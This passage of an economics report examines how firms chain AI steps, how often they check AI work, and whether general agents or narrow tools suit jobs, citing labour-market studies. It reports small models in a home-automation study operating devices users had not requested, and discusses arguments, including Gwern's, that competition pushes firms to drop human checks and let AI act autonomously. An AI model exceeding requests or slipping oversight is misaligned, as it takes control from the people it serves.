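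The October 2026 version of the paper adds 525 groups of business processes, such as managing parts or handling product recalls, from the American Productivity & Quality Center (APQC). Practitioners had already listed the 13,482 steps in these processes in order. The researchers gave each step the labels of the most similar O*NET task if the match was close enough. Only 15% of the steps had such a match, and the rest got no AI label.

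| Prediction | O*NET occupations | APQC processes |
|---|---|---|
| AI steps occur together | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than chance would produce | Average run of 1.16 steps, against 1.09 by chance |
| Neighbouring steps matter | 11 percentage points more likely if AI does the step before, and the same for the step after | Too few comparable steps to test |
| Scattered AI-friendly steps reduce AI use | No detectable effect | One standard deviation more scattering goes with 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations less AI use |

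The neighbour effect falls to 5 or 6 percentage points when the researchers allow for differences between broad groups of occupations, which is still large compared with the 13% of tasks that AI did overall. Steps two places away make little or no difference. The test compares similar steps in different occupations, but O*NET's categories are loose. For example, "analyze operational or research data" includes work by astronomers, statistical assistants and receptionists. Repeating the test on a narrower set of similar steps gave much the same result.

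The evidence on scattering is weaker. The paper's February 2026 version found a significant effect in the O*NET data, but the October version did not. The APQC estimate depends on how similar two descriptions must be for a step to receive an AI label. It is negative at all eleven cut-offs the researchers tried, but ranges from −0.11 to −0.63.

O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the researchers asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to arrange each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable sequence. This method could create the pattern they were looking for. If the model tended to put similar tasks together, and the tasks AI is good at are similar to each other, the AI steps would form runs even if workers don't do them in that order.

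The researchers checked the orderings in several ways. Ten differently worded prompts produced somewhat different sequences but similar results. They also shuffled the steps of 345 documented business processes and asked GPT-5-mini to restore the order. It put 70% of neighbouring pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance, and recovered the whole sequence in 24% of cases. For eight sets of real work records, including traffic fines, loan applications and hospital care for sepsis, it ordered 79% of all pairs correctly. Some of its mistakes came from terse labels. In a travel expenses process, it put "Request Payment" first because it took this to be the employee's request, but the label referred to the finance system's second-to-last step.

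The orderings are good enough to take seriously, and AI steps also cluster in the APQC data, where no language model chose the order. But the data show only that people use Claude for neighbouring tasks, not that anyone passed work from one AI step to the next without looking at it. The average run was 1.45 steps, so at least 55% of runs were only a single step. The usage records date from 2025, and people may well give current agents longer runs of work.

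### The pressure to remove human checks

In the model, firms have reason to check AI's work less often as it becomes more reliable. Suppose AI does every step, all steps are equally reliable and every check takes the same time. The formula implies that a single check at the end takes less human time than adding another in the middle for runs of up to 6 steps if AI succeeds at 80% of steps, 27 steps at 95%, and 137 steps at 99%. Runs of those lengths fail about three-quarters of the time, but discarding the failures still takes less human time than inspecting the work halfway.

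This extreme result depends on treating the AI's work as free. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, include the cost of running the model. Frequent checks are expensive, but with infrequent checks the system has to redo more work after a failure, so there is a best interval between them. In experiments where GPT-6 Astra did the work and a program checked it, their formula correctly predicted the cheapest interval at every checking cost they tried. They also gave the model chains of mathematics problems. Doing a whole chain in a single call required much less input than going step by step, but the answers were less reliable. A firm that pays for computing would therefore space out its checks but still keep some.

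Demirer and colleagues also assume that the final check catches every failure. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a check catches an AI error only with some probability, which depends on the worker's effort. If checks in the three-step example caught 80% of failures, about 7% of the results that the person accepts from the chain would be wrong. That share would be only about 2% if the person instead did B perfectly and checked A and C separately. The chain would also appear slightly faster than before, at 15.4 minutes instead of 16.6, because the person would send fewer failures back, so an employer who measured only time would see careless checking as an improvement.

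The person checking the AI's work may also know less about it. When firms in the model can redesign jobs, they pay only for the skill needed to check the end of a chain. Nobody needs the skills for the automated steps, so the job is cheaper to fill. But someone who has never found data for a report may not notice that the AI used the wrong data.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. People who had used it for 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. However, experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving every action to watching for problems.

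Among businesses that connect to Claude through their own software, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each action becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which is close to the reasoning in the chaining model. Claude Code's own questions replace some of these checks, as it asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These figures are from late 2025 and early 2026, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions in the business data. Only 0.8% of those actions appeared to be irreversible, so the same level of human involvement could be riskier in a medical practice or a bank.

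*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that firms will go further and use AI without adequate human checks. It argues that automation keeps getting cheaper, while checking gets more expensive because experts are scarce and the results of longer tasks take longer to appear. In the chaining model, the firm always checks the end of the chain because a failed product is worth nothing to it, but a firm has less reason to check if its customers bear the losses from hidden mistakes.

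### Whether a chain needs a general model

Chaining favors AI that can do several different steps in a row, but the same model doesn't have to do them all. Demirer and colleagues assume one general-purpose technology whose quality affects every step, so they don't compare general and narrow systems. Their formula uses only the success rates, so three narrow tools with the same rates as the AI in the three-step example would also take about 17 minutes, provided they could pass work to each other without errors. If a specialist tool raised the success rate at step B from 80% to 95%, the chain would take 14 minutes.

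Narrow models could also do some of the checking. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), which describes an AI agent sold to businesses, argues that checking every step is practical only if the checker is cheap, and that small specialist models are cheap enough to do it by default. It reports that the system built around the main model, including these checks, improved results by 7 to about 15 percentage points, though most of the gain came from how the system structured the work. It doesn't report how much the checks slow the agent down.

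Such a system could remove people from the middle of a chain while keeping the checks, if the automated checks were good enough. Whether they are good enough for complicated work is still uncertain, because the Remote Labor Index's automated judge was much more lenient than its human graders.

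## One general system or many narrow tools

Every narrow tool costs something to choose, connect to a firm's records and maintain, even if it does only a few hours of work a year. A general agent can spread most of that cost over many tasks. This is the reasoning behind premise 4, that one general system covers a job's side tasks more cheaply than many narrow tools do. Whether the premise holds depends on how many people do each task the same way and how much more the general system costs to run.

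### When a narrow tool pays for itself

Suppose a job has 40 tasks and takes 1,800 hours a year, at $40 an hour. Ten main tasks take up 80% of the time, so each takes 144 hours and costs the employer $5,760 a year. The other 30 are side tasks that take 12 hours each and cost $480. A narrow tool for any one task costs $5,000 a year, however many workers use it. An employer with one such worker would save $760 a year by automating a main task but lose $4,520 by automating a side task. A firm with 100 such workers spends $48,000 a year on each side task, more than nine times the price of the tool. A firm needs at least 11 such workers for the tool to save money on a side task.

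Suppose the firm could use a general agent instead. The agent costs $4,000 a year, plus $200 for each task the firm sets it up to do. It also costs $10 for every hour of work it replaces, compared with $1 for a narrow tool, because it runs on a larger model and staff have to check it more often. The table gives the yearly cost of one side task, leaving out the $4,000.

| Workers | Staff do it | Narrow tool | General agent |
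|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $480 | $5,012 | $320 |
| 20 | $9,600 | $5,240 | $2,600 |
| 45 | $21,600 | $5,540 | $5,600 |
| 100 | $48,000 | $6,200 | $12,200 |

With one worker, the agent saves $160 on each side task, or $4,800 on all 30, which just covers its fixed cost. It costs ten times as much to run as the narrow tool, so it remains the cheaper choice only up to 44 workers.

The workers don't all have to be at the same firm. A software company could sell one tool to 100 surgeries with one receptionist each and spread the cost over all of them, if they do the task in much the same way. That is plausible for insurance claims, because insurers dictate the forms, but less so for finding out which doctor has gone home. Premise 4 is therefore strongest for side tasks that are rare and differ between employers.

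An employer with one worker may save nothing until it eliminates the whole position, as in the earlier surgery example. Forty narrow tools would cost about $202,000 a year, far more than the worker's $72,000 wage. The general agent could do all 40 tasks for $30,000. Using narrow tools for the ten main tasks and the agent for the rest would cost about $65,000, still less than the wage.

These figures assume that the agent does the work as well as the worker does. If each side task comes up 48 times a year, extra mistakes on just two of those occasions (about 4%), costing $80 each, would cancel the $160 that the agent saves on it. The best agent in ORGWorld, the test of simulated workdays, failed to complete about 30% of them, so an employer may not get the saving yet.

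### Drexler's case for services

The question of whether many narrow systems can replace a general one predates today's office agents. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued against the common expectation that AI development would end in a single, self-improving agent with every ability. People value AI for services such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and none of these requires every ability. New demands require new services, but AI can also develop those, so a collection that includes this development service could expand to cover any task. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services, using "comprehensive" to mean the same as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

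Drexler points out that engineers already build broad systems from narrow components. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers has separate components for vision, planning and speech recognition, and its developers can test each one and reuse it elsewhere. Optimising a component for one task also tends to remove whatever the task doesn't need, which leaves no spare capacity for unrelated goals such as world domination. Packing every function into one agent would make it harder to build, and Drexler sees little benefit in doing so.

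The development service matters most for premise 4. If AI can write and maintain narrow tools cheaply, the $5,000 cost in the example falls. Below $308, a narrow tool is cheaper than the general agent even for a task that only one person does.

Drexler considers general agents useful as one service among others, and he expects some services to coordinate the rest and present them through a single interface. An employer who bought a complete set of these services might not notice any difference from a general agent. But someone would have to build the coordinator, and several of Drexler's critics think that is the hard part.

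### Why critics expected unified systems to win

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, argued that in deep learning, one system trained to go from raw input to final output tends to beat a system assembled from separately designed parts. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing. Shah expected collections of services to come first because they need less computing power, but thought a single agent would do better at most tasks once someone could build one.

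Drexler's report treats end-to-end training as powerful but limited in scope, because a broad ability consists of many tasks with different inputs and outputs. A developer could train one system to turn a phone call into an appointment and another to turn a bill into a payment. But it's harder to identify a single input and output for a receptionist's whole day.

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubts that complex tasks divide up neatly. To write the comments, Ngo relied on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on conversations, essays and background knowledge and changed during the writing. It isn't obvious how a service that understood the ideas would pass that impression to a service that wrote the essay. Ngo accepts that advanced AI might contain modules, but thinks that requiring people to specify or understand what each module does would make the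 system uncompetitive with one that learned its own internal structure.

Ngo argues that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. Even if the tasks did divide neatly, merging many services that needed similar abilities would probably be more efficient than keeping them separate, especially if the merged system could pick up new tasks without retraining. This argument applies well to side tasks. Chasing a missing letter and telling a patient that test results have arrived require understanding speech, reading records and knowing how the surgery works. A firm that used separate tools would pay for these abilities twice, unless the tools could share them.

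Ngo also suspects that combining services to do something new requires a broad understanding of the world. At the surgery, the receptionist uses that understanding to work out what a caller needs and which system to use. If narrow tools did every listed task, something would still have to decide which tool should handle each request and notice when none fitted. Rare and irregular side tasks make this harder, since nobody can write rules for all of them in advance.

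### Gwern on tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky suggested a different approach, in which advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which recommends a route but leaves a person to decide whether to take it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern calls such a system a tool AI and thinks that competition will favour agent AIs, which act for themselves.

Part of the argument is Amdahl's law, applied to the person who oversees the AI. In high-frequency trading, that person soon becomes the slowest step, so the firm may gain by removing them even if the AI is worse in some other respect. Gwern's other example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and from around 2007 their own mistakes increasingly decided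 who won.

Gwern also argues that acting makes AI more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and what experiment to run next will learn more efficiently than one that takes whatever a person gives it. An agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so with enough training to learn when acting helps, it should perform at least as well as the tool.

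Both arguments support autonomy much more than generality. Chess engines and trading programs are very narrow, but they do better without a person in the loop. An employer could follow Gwern's advice by buying ten narrow tools and letting each act without approval. The argument that an agent can always imitate a tool also leaves out running costs. A general model may be able to do everything a small one does but cost too much to use for sorting a million emails.

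Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure towards autonomy to continue. That pressure could also lead employers to choose general systems, because once a job has no person left in it, nobody is there to choose between the narrow tools.

### Hanson on the size of an efficient service

The economist Robin Hanson thinks Drexler and his critics disagree about how "lumpy" services are. A service is a large lump if it does many tasks and would be much less efficient if split up. The critics expect productive efficiency to create very large lumps, and Drexler expects mostly small ones.

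Hanson compares this to an old dispute about firms. Most scholars today don't expect a few giant firms to dominate capitalism, even without regulation, though Marx and Engels predicted it. Economists study the boundary of a firm by asking what it makes for itself and what it buys from others. A firm tends to do better making something itself if the work needs close coordination with its main decisions or is hard to write a useful contract for. Otherwise, buying is usually more efficient. Hanson accuses the critics of assuming that AI will be unified, and of ignoring how often people have overestimated the ease of building huge firms and large, unstructured software systems. Even the best machine learning systems of the time had plenty of internal structure, and he expected broader systems to need more.

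This helps with premise 4, because the answer can differ from task to task. One system should probably answer the phone, judge urgency and book the appointment, for the same reason that one receptionist does. Ordering printer paper could go to a separate tool with almost no loss. The loss from passing work between tools is much like the loss from hand-offs between workers in the models of job design, and an employer could in principle measure it.

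The forces that keep firms small may not keep AI systems narrow to the same extent. Large firms are hard to run partly because managers have limited attention and employees have their own interests. A general model that takes on another task doesn't need another manager, and it may cost no more to run on the tasks it already does. However, giving a general agent more instructions and tools can make it worse at each task, a problem similar to that of an overstretched manager.

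### How foundation models changed the question

Since 2019, most developers have come to rely on foundation models, which learn from a very broad range of data and can be adapted to many tasks. A developer might train the model further on examples of one task, or simply give it instructions and access to the right software. Before this shift, it was natural to imagine that developers would train a separate system for each service.

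Suppose that training a separate system for each task costs $10 million, while a general model costs $5 billion plus $1 million for each task it is adapted to. For 100 tasks, separate systems cost $1 billion and the general model costs $5.1 billion. For 1,000 tasks, separate systems cost $10 billion and the general model costs $6 billion. The general model becomes cheaper at 556 tasks. Once it exists, adapting it to another task costs a tenth as much as training a separate system, so a task that was too rare to justify its own system may be worth automating.

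This supports Ngo's point about shared faculties, since every task draws on the same expensive training. But the product an employer buys can still be narrow. With OpenAI's workspace agents in ChatGPT, for example, a user describes a workflow the team does often, and ChatGPT defines the steps, connects the tools and tests the result. An agent that only prepares account summaries is a narrow product, even though its model could also write poetry or debug software. In Hanson's terms, training has become very lumpy, but developers can still build services as small as they like on top of it.

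Drexler argues in his report that a system can have broad knowledge of the world and still perform one bounded task. His main example is machine translation. A system that translates medical papers does better if it knows some medicine.

Premise 4 therefore combines two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first is that a general model is cheaper than many separately trained narrow models, which foundation models have made much more plausible. The second is that an employer does better with one general agent than with many narrow products. Foundation models have lowered the cost of general agents, but they have also lowered the cost of narrow products. A firm that can make a narrow product by describing a workflow no longer has to pay anything like $5,000 for it.

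### Specialists and a generalist in an artificial market

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether a generalist would drive out specialists when they compete. The researchers created a market of AI agents that bid for the right to take the next step in a piece of work. The winner pays its bid to the agent that took the previous step, so an agent earns money by leaving the work in a state that others will pay to continue. The agent that successfully finishes the work collects a reward. Every agent also pays rent. The system replaces bankrupt agents with revised versions and makes variants of the richest ones.

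In one experiment, the agents answered financial questions about companies using four software tools, and each specialist had access to only one. Qi and colleagues then added a generalist with access to all four. The number of generalists rose briefly after about 11 tasks but soon fell back to one. Two groups of specialists, one that searched company filings and one that searched the web, grew to five to eight agents each. The specialists had developed precise rules for when to act and what evidence to accept, while the generalist had accumulated a long set of vaguer instructions.

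The market averaged 52.5% on the financial questions, compared with 45% for a single agent with all the tools. In mathematics, using the model Llama 3.1 8B, the market's average run scored 43.9%, below the single agent's 51.9%, although its best run scored 57.0%. A firm that couldn't tell in advance which run would be best would have done better with the single agent.

All the agents ran on the same general model and differed only in their instructions and tools, so the experiment supports narrow roles but not narrow models. It also used small sets of well-defined questions. Financial research has obvious work for a specialist in company filings, but a surgery may not have regular work for a specialist in missing letters.

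### Small models and frontier models

Specialisation could also save money by letting a firm use smaller models. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can train a small model further until it is reliable enough at its task. They also expect agents to break work into pieces so simple that a large model's broader understanding would add little. These are their replies to the objection that a large general model will always beat a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. According to *Exstill* (2026), a report on a chip for running AI models, Belcak and colleagues estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They also estimate that small models could handle 40 to 70% of the calls that three open-source agent systems make to large models. *Small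 Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, similarly recommends small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases.

Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tried this on a home-automation system that people use. The system calls a language model for five purposes: working out what the user wants, classifying the request, controlling devices, planning longer automations and writing code for them. They tested nine models on 280 cases. The "local" models in the table run on the owner's machine, so the owner pays for the machine but not for each call.

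| Arrangement | Accuracy | Cost of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 does everything | 95.4% | $12.13 |
| Sonnet 5 plans and writes code; the best local model for each purpose does the rest | 93.9% | $2.15 |
| The best local model for each purpose | 91.8% | $0 |
| One local model, Gemma4 26B, does everything | 90.7% | $0 |

Most of the saving comes from using the large model only where it helps. Device control accounted for 81% of the spending, because each request includes a list of every device in the building, but a medium-sized local model did it almost as well as the large one. The exception was code, where Sonnet 5 got every case right and Gemma4 26B got 80%.

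The researchers then tried three arrangements on a live installation, with 46 requests. The system completed 40 when the large model did everything, and 39, at 28% of the cost, when the large model did only the planning and code. It completed 36 when everything ran locally.

Choosing a different local model for each purpose improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over using Gemma4 26B throughout. The local models were also general models, not specially trained for home automation. The study is therefore strong evidence for using cheaper models but weak evidence for using many different ones. It also found a danger in choosing a model by its average score. When asked to operate devices that the building didn't have, one small model tried to operate a device anyway on 87% of requests. In most such errors across all the models, the model chose a real device that the user hadn't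 asked for.

Even when small models do most of the work, a large one may still have to coordinate them. In *Delegent* (2026), a frontier model delegates easy parts of a task to a small model. When GPT-6.1 Sol delegated to a 27-billion-parameter model, the total cost per task in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, fell to 38% of what it had been, with no loss in tasks completed. Spending on the frontier model fell by more than half in eight of nine evaluations. The small models performed much worse on their own. This arrangement resembles Drexler's collection of services in some ways, but the coordinator is a general agent of the kind his critics expected.

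Choosing between frontier models saves much less. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) found that no single model led at everything in the summer of 2026. For example, Claude Fable 5 was well ahead at working on large codebases, and GPT-5.6 Sol was well ahead at long professional tasks. But always picking the cheapest model within one point of the best saved only about 5%, because the leader at each kind of task usually won by a wide margin.

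The largest savings come from software that does only one thing. *Skim* (2026) describes hand-written programs for nine website tasks that cost between 17.7 and 100.7 times less to run than a general web agent and were just as accurate. If the general agent costs 50 cents per use and the program costs 2 cents, a program that costs $5,000 to write pays for itself after about 10,400 uses. A side task that comes up 48 times a year would take more than two centuries to reach that number. If an AI system could write the program for $20, the savings on the same task would cover that cost in less than a year.

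That calculation leaves out the work of deciding when to use the program. *Skim* warns that running a frontier model over a whole website to check whether a program applies could cancel the saving. It also found that cheaper models nearly matched frontier models when given only the relevant part of a page, but did much worse when they had to find that part themselves. This fits Ngo's suspicion that the hard part is knowing which service to use. It may therefore be worth paying for a general model to recognise unusual requests, even if narrow programs then do most of the work.

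### What developers are trying to sell

Developers' products suggest that they see demand for general agents. When OpenAI launched its Frontier platform in February 2026, it promised to take companies beyond "isolated use cases to AI coworkers that work across the business". The platform gives agents shared context, onboarding and feedback, as an employer would a new employee. Fortune (2026) describes it as a bid to become the "operating system of the enterprise", because it connects agents to customer records, human resources software and ticketing tools and lets them run processes across these systems. This is close to the "drop-in remote worker", though OpenAI calls the agents coworkers and also mentions setting clear limits on what they may do.

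Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Cowork brings the autonomy of its coding agent to everyday office work. Users give Claude access to a folder, and it plans and carries out tasks there without instructions at each step. Axios adds that companies were still struggling to see productivity gains from AI, so a general product may attract customers before it makes them much more productive.

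*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, warns about the dangers of agentic AI but agrees that companies are making AI more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Investors also have a reason to like agents, because they can roughly price one by the wage of the person it replaces, while the value of a tool that helps with a few tasks is harder to estimate. Companies that sell general models benefit when customers use those models for more things, so their announcements are better evidence of what they hope to sell than of what would cost an employer least.

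The same companies also sell narrow products. Each of Anthropic's ten finance agents does a particular kind of work, and each of OpenAI's workspace agents starts from one recurring workflow. A surgery could set up a workspace agent for each regular task, but someone would first have to describe each task to ChatGPT, and the receptionist would still handle any side task that nobody had thought to describe.

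## What employers did after automating part of a job

An employer who has automated part of a job can stop there, redesign the job around the remaining work, or look for a system that does the rest. If the argument for general agents is right, the first two should be temporary. Employers would automate the easy tasks, find they had saved little, and pay for a system that covers the whole job. If they can use the freed time well, partial automation could last for years, and narrow tools might be enough.

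Almost no studies record whether a firm bought narrow or general AI. Researchers mostly observe employment, job advertisements and what managers tell interviewers, so the evidence on premise 4 is indirect. The evidence on premises 2 and 3 is better because it covers what happened to the workers and sometimes to the leftover tasks.

### Doing one task or a little of everything

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) test whether it matters how AI's effects are spread across a job. For each occupation at each firm, they measure the average exposure of its tasks to the firm's own AI applications and how concentrated that exposure is in a few tasks.

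Suppose two jobs each have five tasks of equal length. In the first job, AI does a fifth of the work in every task. In the second, it does all of one task and none of the others. Average exposure to AI is 20% in both, but the second worker can spend 25% more time on each of the four remaining tasks, while AI already does part of every task the first worker has. The paper's examples are a customer service chatbot, which affects most of the job, and software that files expense reports, which affects one small part of it.

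The data cover 2014 to 2023 and include about 58 million LinkedIn profiles linked to listed companies. The researchers looked for employees who described building AI for their employer, used a language model to extract what each system did, and compared these descriptions with the tasks in O*NET. The same occupation could be exposed at one firm and not at another. At JPMorgan Chase, for example, the systems for forecasting and fraud detection most resembled the work of accountants and other financial specialists, while at Walmart the systems for pricing and supply chains most resembled the work of buyers and purchasing managers.

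Firms that adopt AI may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring. To account for this, Hampole and colleagues used firms' tendency to recruit from the same universities year after year. If one bank's usual university starts producing more AI graduates and its rival's doesn't, the first bank can adopt AI more cheaply for reasons that have little to do with its own prospects.

In one study, raising an occupation's average exposure by one standard deviation (a typical difference between jobs) cut its share of the firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years. Raising the concentration of exposure by one standard deviation increased that share by about 7.5%, offsetting about half of the loss.

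This matters for the choice between narrow tools and general agents because a narrow tool concentrates exposure in one task, while a general agent spreads it over many. If both automated the same total amount of work, the general agent would probably leave fewer people in the occupation. The result also supports the "focus" effect in Gans and Goldfarb's model, since workers seem to become more valuable when they can move their time to tasks that AI hasn't affected.

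Employers still wouldn't necessarily prefer the general agent. Hampole and colleagues also found that adopting AI increased firms' revenue, productivity, profits and total employment. These firms gained from partial automation years before anyone could buy a general agent, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of premise 2. But the firms were large, and large employers can pool leftover work more easily.

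The overall effect on jobs was small. Within firms, employment in the highly paid and highly exposed occupations fell by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed ones, but faster growth at firms that used AI slightly more than offset this decline. Business, financial and engineering occupations lost the most, nearly 2% of their employment share over five years. Food preparation workers also lost share even though AI did little of their work, because their employers rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly.

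The main weakness for this report is that the data end in 2023 and count only AI that firms developed themselves, so they leave out the narrow tools and general agents that employers can now buy. LinkedIn also over-represents professionals, so the results may not apply to receptionists. The exposure measure depends on similar wording, although some evidence suggests that it captures replacement. When a task's exposure rose by one standard deviation, the firm's demand for related skills in its job advertisements fell by 2%.

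### Job postings after the arrival of agents

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) compares exposure to AI agents with exposure to AI in general. It uses records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. The paper counts a response as agentic if it ended with the model calling an outside tool, for example to run code or edit a file. Agentic responses made up 8.5% of the text that OpenRouter's models processed in September 2025 and 76.8% a year later.

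The researchers couldn't see which firms used agents, so they inferred each firm's exposure from its share price. A firm has high agentic exposure if its shares tend to outperform the market in weeks when agent use grows quickly. They then compared this exposure with 34.8 million job postings from 1,784 listed companies in the United States.

Firms with agentic exposure one standard deviation higher had 2.1% lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine. Exposure to AI in general, considered alone, predicted a fall of about 2.1% over nine months. With both measures included, only agentic exposure still predicted fewer postings, so some of the apparent effect of AI in general may come from agents.

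The second test used the release of Claude Code 2.0, an improved version of Anthropic's coding agent, on 29 September 2025. Over the following six months, firms posted 4.7% fewer jobs for each standard deviation of agentic exposure they already had, or 4.2% fewer after allowing for general AI exposure. For a firm with the average number of postings, roughly 2,000, a 4.2% reduction is about 82 postings. Before the release, postings at more and less exposed firms had followed similar paths.

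The table shows how the effect differed by type of job, again for one standard deviation of agentic exposure over six months.

| Type of posting | Change for this type | Change for the comparison group | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior job titles | −0.4% | −4.5% | Yes |
| At least 6 years' experience | +1.5% | −4.9% | Yes |
| Junior job titles | −5.0% | −3.7% | No |
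| At most 1 year's experience | −3.3% | −3.5% | No |
| Expects the use of AI tools | −0.2% | −5.2% | Only at the weaker 10% level |

Postings for senior jobs don't seem to have declined, but postings for junior jobs fell no more than the rest. Only about a tenth of postings were junior and another tenth senior, so most of the lost postings were probably for mid-level jobs. This differs a little from the common claim that AI agents mainly replace beginners.

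Postings that expected people to use AI tools also held up, which could mean that some firms were redesigning jobs around AI while advertising fewer of the old ones. But these postings were only 2.3% of the total. Advertised wages didn't fall at the more exposed firms.

Scores based on the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do poorly predicted which firms would cut their postings. That fits the view that a list of separate tasks misses something important about how AI affects a job. But the scores were averaged over each company's occupations, and they may have predicted poorly because that average is crude.

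Borri and colleagues define an agent by its use of tools, which in the terms used earlier captures some autonomy and some permissions but not generality. An agent that only matched invoices to orders would count, while a chatbot that could discuss any subject would not. The contrast between agents and AI in general is therefore stronger evidence for Gwern's claim that firms gain from letting AI act than for premise 4.

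Inferring exposure from share prices is also a serious weakness. When agent use grows, investors might buy a company's shares because the company uses agents, because it sells something agents need, or for an unrelated reason. In a check against company filings, firms with one standard deviation more exposure were 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in the next six months, compared with an average of 5.5%. The measure seems to pick up something about agents, but a firm can mention them without using them much.

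The estimated effect after the release was largest in health, at 6.7%, and small and statistically insignificant in technology and telecommunications. This is also puzzling, because one might expect a better coding agent to affect technology companies first. Health companies might have been cutting back for reasons the study didn't control for.

### Less hiring and few layoffs

For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic researchers conducted 66 interviews at 58 American businesses that use Claude, including manufacturers, law firms, hedge funds, trucking companies and start-ups. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the businesses were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the position was eliminated. Most of the reductions came from firms that expected to grow without the extra staff they would once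 have needed. About a third came from leaving a position empty after someone resigned.

An employer can save money from partial automation by hiring less, even though it can't dismiss part of a worker. Suppose a firm has ten workers and AI saves each of them a fifth of their time. The existing work now takes eight people's time, so the firm can take on 25% more work before it has to hire anyone. If it isn't growing, it can wait for two people to leave and share out their work. Either way, the firm saves on wages without fully automating anyone's job. This weakens premise 2 for employers who are growing or have regular turnover, as long as their workers can take over each other's tasks. A surgery with one receptionist and a steady number of patients would save little this way.

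Employers more often used AI to increase output than to cut costs. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026) reports that, of the uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% increased output and 19% reduced costs. One start-up thought it would need four times as many employees without AI. An employer who mainly wants more output has less reason to care whether AI eliminates the whole cost of a worker's wage, though removing the worker might still let the AI produce more.

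Contractors fared worse than employees. Nine businesses reduced outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services, and offshore contractors were especially affected. Bundling may explain this. A firm that outsources a task has already separated it from its employees' jobs, written down what it wants, and arranged for someone to hand the result back. Giving the same task to AI then requires little further unbundling. If so, AI may be replacing work that was already weakly bundled and that a narrow tool could often do.

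Anthropic sells the product these businesses use, and people who are happy with Claude may have been more willing to talk. The researchers chose the businesses for variety, so the two-thirds figure isn't an estimate for the whole economy. Managers may also prefer to describe a layoff as a reorganisation. Neely calls the study "a signal rather than a census", but notes that the finance chief of the software company ServiceNow told investors something similar in October. Borri and colleagues, using entirely different data, also found fewer job postings, although postings can fall for many reasons.

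### Attempts to remove whole positions

One of the 58 businesses came close to automating a whole role. It introduced an agent that checks documents against its approval rules, then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Checking documents against rules may fill most of a reviewer's day, so the business could get most of the saving from an agent that did only this kind of work. It still planned to hire a few reviewers, perhaps because some documents fall outside the rules or someone has to take responsibility for the decisions.

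Another business decided it didn't need junior analysts because executives could use AI to query its databases themselves. The executives could get answers faster, but the analysts' job had also included learning which results to distrust. Neely points out that people learn this by writing queries and defending them. A firm could easily overlook this task because nobody asks for it and the harm from losing it may not appear for years. By then the firm may need experienced analysts and have no one to promote.

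In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. In August the bank apologised and kept the jobs, saying that it hadn't properly considered everything relevant to the decision.

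If the union's account is right, the leftover calls went to people who already had other work, some of whom probably cost more to employ than the workers the bank planned to dismiss. Premise 3 describes this kind of cost. However, the case shows only that the voice bot didn't cover enough of the job. A more general agent might have handled the remaining calls, or it might have made different mistakes. Keeping the bot and reducing staff gradually as calls fell could also have worked better than either the bank's plan or a more general agent.

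### Redesigning jobs around the remaining work

Most of the 58 businesses that got a lot of value from AI seem to have changed people's jobs instead of eliminating them. In *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, Faisal (2026) describes how some businesses gave one person responsibility for an entire workflow that several people used to share, while others moved staff to tasks that had become bottlenecks, such as reviewing code, making sales judgements and making strategic decisions. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs*, quotes Anthropic's description of moving people "toward the tasks that AI can't yet accomplish". At a law firm where AI drafts some documents, junior and senior lawyers now review the drafts together so that the juniors still learn to judge them.

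Broader jobs can increase demand for general AI without replacing the worker. A salesperson who takes over a whole workflow might need help with both contracts and spreadsheets. A general assistant suits that job because the employer can't easily predict what help the salesperson will need. The assistant doesn't need much autonomy, though, because the salesperson still keeps track of the context between tasks and handles the AI's mistakes.

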